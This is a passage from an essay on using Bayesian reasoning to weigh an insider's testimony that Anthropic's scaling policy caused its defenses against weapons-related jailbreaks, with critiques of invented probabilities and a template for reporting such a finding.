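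An evaluator could also measure how much better the models resist jailbreaks on weapons than on other dangerous subjects that the policy didn't cover. A large gap would fit Karnofsky's claim, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that staff worried more about weapons. The evaluator would therefore want to know whether the gap opened before or after the company adopted the policy.

The 2026 revision removed the threat of a pause, which allows one more check on Karnofsky's testimony. He thinks the old policy worked mostly because everyone at Anthropic knew that its leaders had publicly backed a goal, and much less because the company might have to pause. If he is right, work on the roadmap's goals should not slow. If it does, the threat probably mattered more than he thought, although the new goals also differ from the old ones, which could itself explain a slowdown.

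### The worry about invented numbers

All of these results depend on probabilities that someone made up. In *Updating Bayesian(s)*, Zaks (2020) criticized a gap between the method's principles and political scientists' use of it, arguing that researchers had too little guidance on how to carry it out and that its supporters said too little about what could go wrong.

Zaks later tried the method on an invented murder with two suspects, Adam and Bertrand. A witness had seen Adam's car near the scene. Bertrand had a credit card receipt from an out-of-town restaurant, but had also left the victim a voicemail asking for paperwork to be dropped off near the scene. Zaks gave equal starting probabilities to Adam acting alone, Bertrand acting alone and the two plotting together. She chose what she considered fairly conservative figures for the evidence, and the formula returned a 92 percent chance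 of a plot. This alarmed her because no evidence connected the two men to each other or either of them to the killing itself.

Most of that 92 percent comes from two choices. Zaks judged the voicemail 12 times as likely if the men were plotting as if Adam acted alone, and she started by assuming that a plot was no less likely than a single killer. If a plot starts out only a tenth as likely as either man acting alone, the same evidence gives 54 percent. The method can easily produce a confident answer from thin evidence, but because Zaks wrote down her figures, readers can see which ones led to the result.

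*Understanding Bayesianism* (Bennett, Charman and Fairfield 2021) had already answered her first article with a much more positive view of the method. In *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of Fairfield and Charman's later book, Bennett (2022) adds that he knows of nobody who has recommended a formal calculation for every piece of evidence in a case. He expects most researchers to use Bayesian reasoning informally, or to calculate for one or a few important pieces. He also repeats a colleague's defense of the method, which is that researchers have to make these judgments anyway and the method makes them visible.

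Fairfield and Charman concede to critics that qualitative evidence doesn't determine exact probabilities, and that numbers may disguise vague judgments with "false precision." Their formal analysis of the Chilean reform ran longer than Fairfield's original article, which covered that case and three others. They also warn that when the evidence points in different directions, small changes in the figures can reverse the conclusion. They see more value in using the method to find out why two people disagree.

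Readers can use the table to find out why they disagree. In this case, one reader ends at 86 percent and another at 43. Lowering the starting chance from 50 to 25 percent takes the first reader down to 68, and trusting the witnesses less accounts for the remaining 25 points. Since trust explains more of the gap, the two would do better to discuss how freely Anthropic's staff can speak than to argue about what the company was like in 2023. If they can't agree on a starting chance, the interviewer can follow another of Fairfield and Charman's suggestions and publish only the ratios, so that readers can apply their own starting chance.

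### A template for reporting the finding

The example column uses Karnofsky's real statement and leaves out the imagined researcher. The low result combines a 30 percent chance for the first link with the doubtful reader's 28 percent for the second. The high result combines 70 percent for the first link with 82 percent for the second, the figure for a reader who trusts Karnofsky much more.

| What to report | Example |
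|---|---|
| The claim, with a date | Without outside advocacy, Anthropic would not have reached its level of resistance to weapons-related jailbreaks by February 2026 |
| The main rival | Anthropic would have reached it by then for other reasons |
| The links | From advocacy to the policy, and from the policy to the defenses |
| Who said what, and how they know | Karnofsky credits the policy with the defenses; he advised on carrying it out, but joined the staff after its adoption |
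| The witness's interests | Helped devise such policies; works at Anthropic; married to its president; was defending a revision he led |
| Independence | One witness; no separate account from someone with a different interest |
| Starting chances and ratios (illustrative) | 50% for each link; a ratio near 1 for the first and 0.8/0.5 for the second |
| Result, with a range | 62% for the second link and 31% for both; between 8% and 57% for both under other reasonable figures |
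| Records that could change it | Early drafts of the policy, correspondence with METR, research plans from before September 2023 |
| The finding in words | A well-placed insider with a stake in the answer credits the policy with the defenses, which makes that link somewhat more likely than not. His account doesn't establish that Anthropic needed outside advocates to adopt such a policy. |
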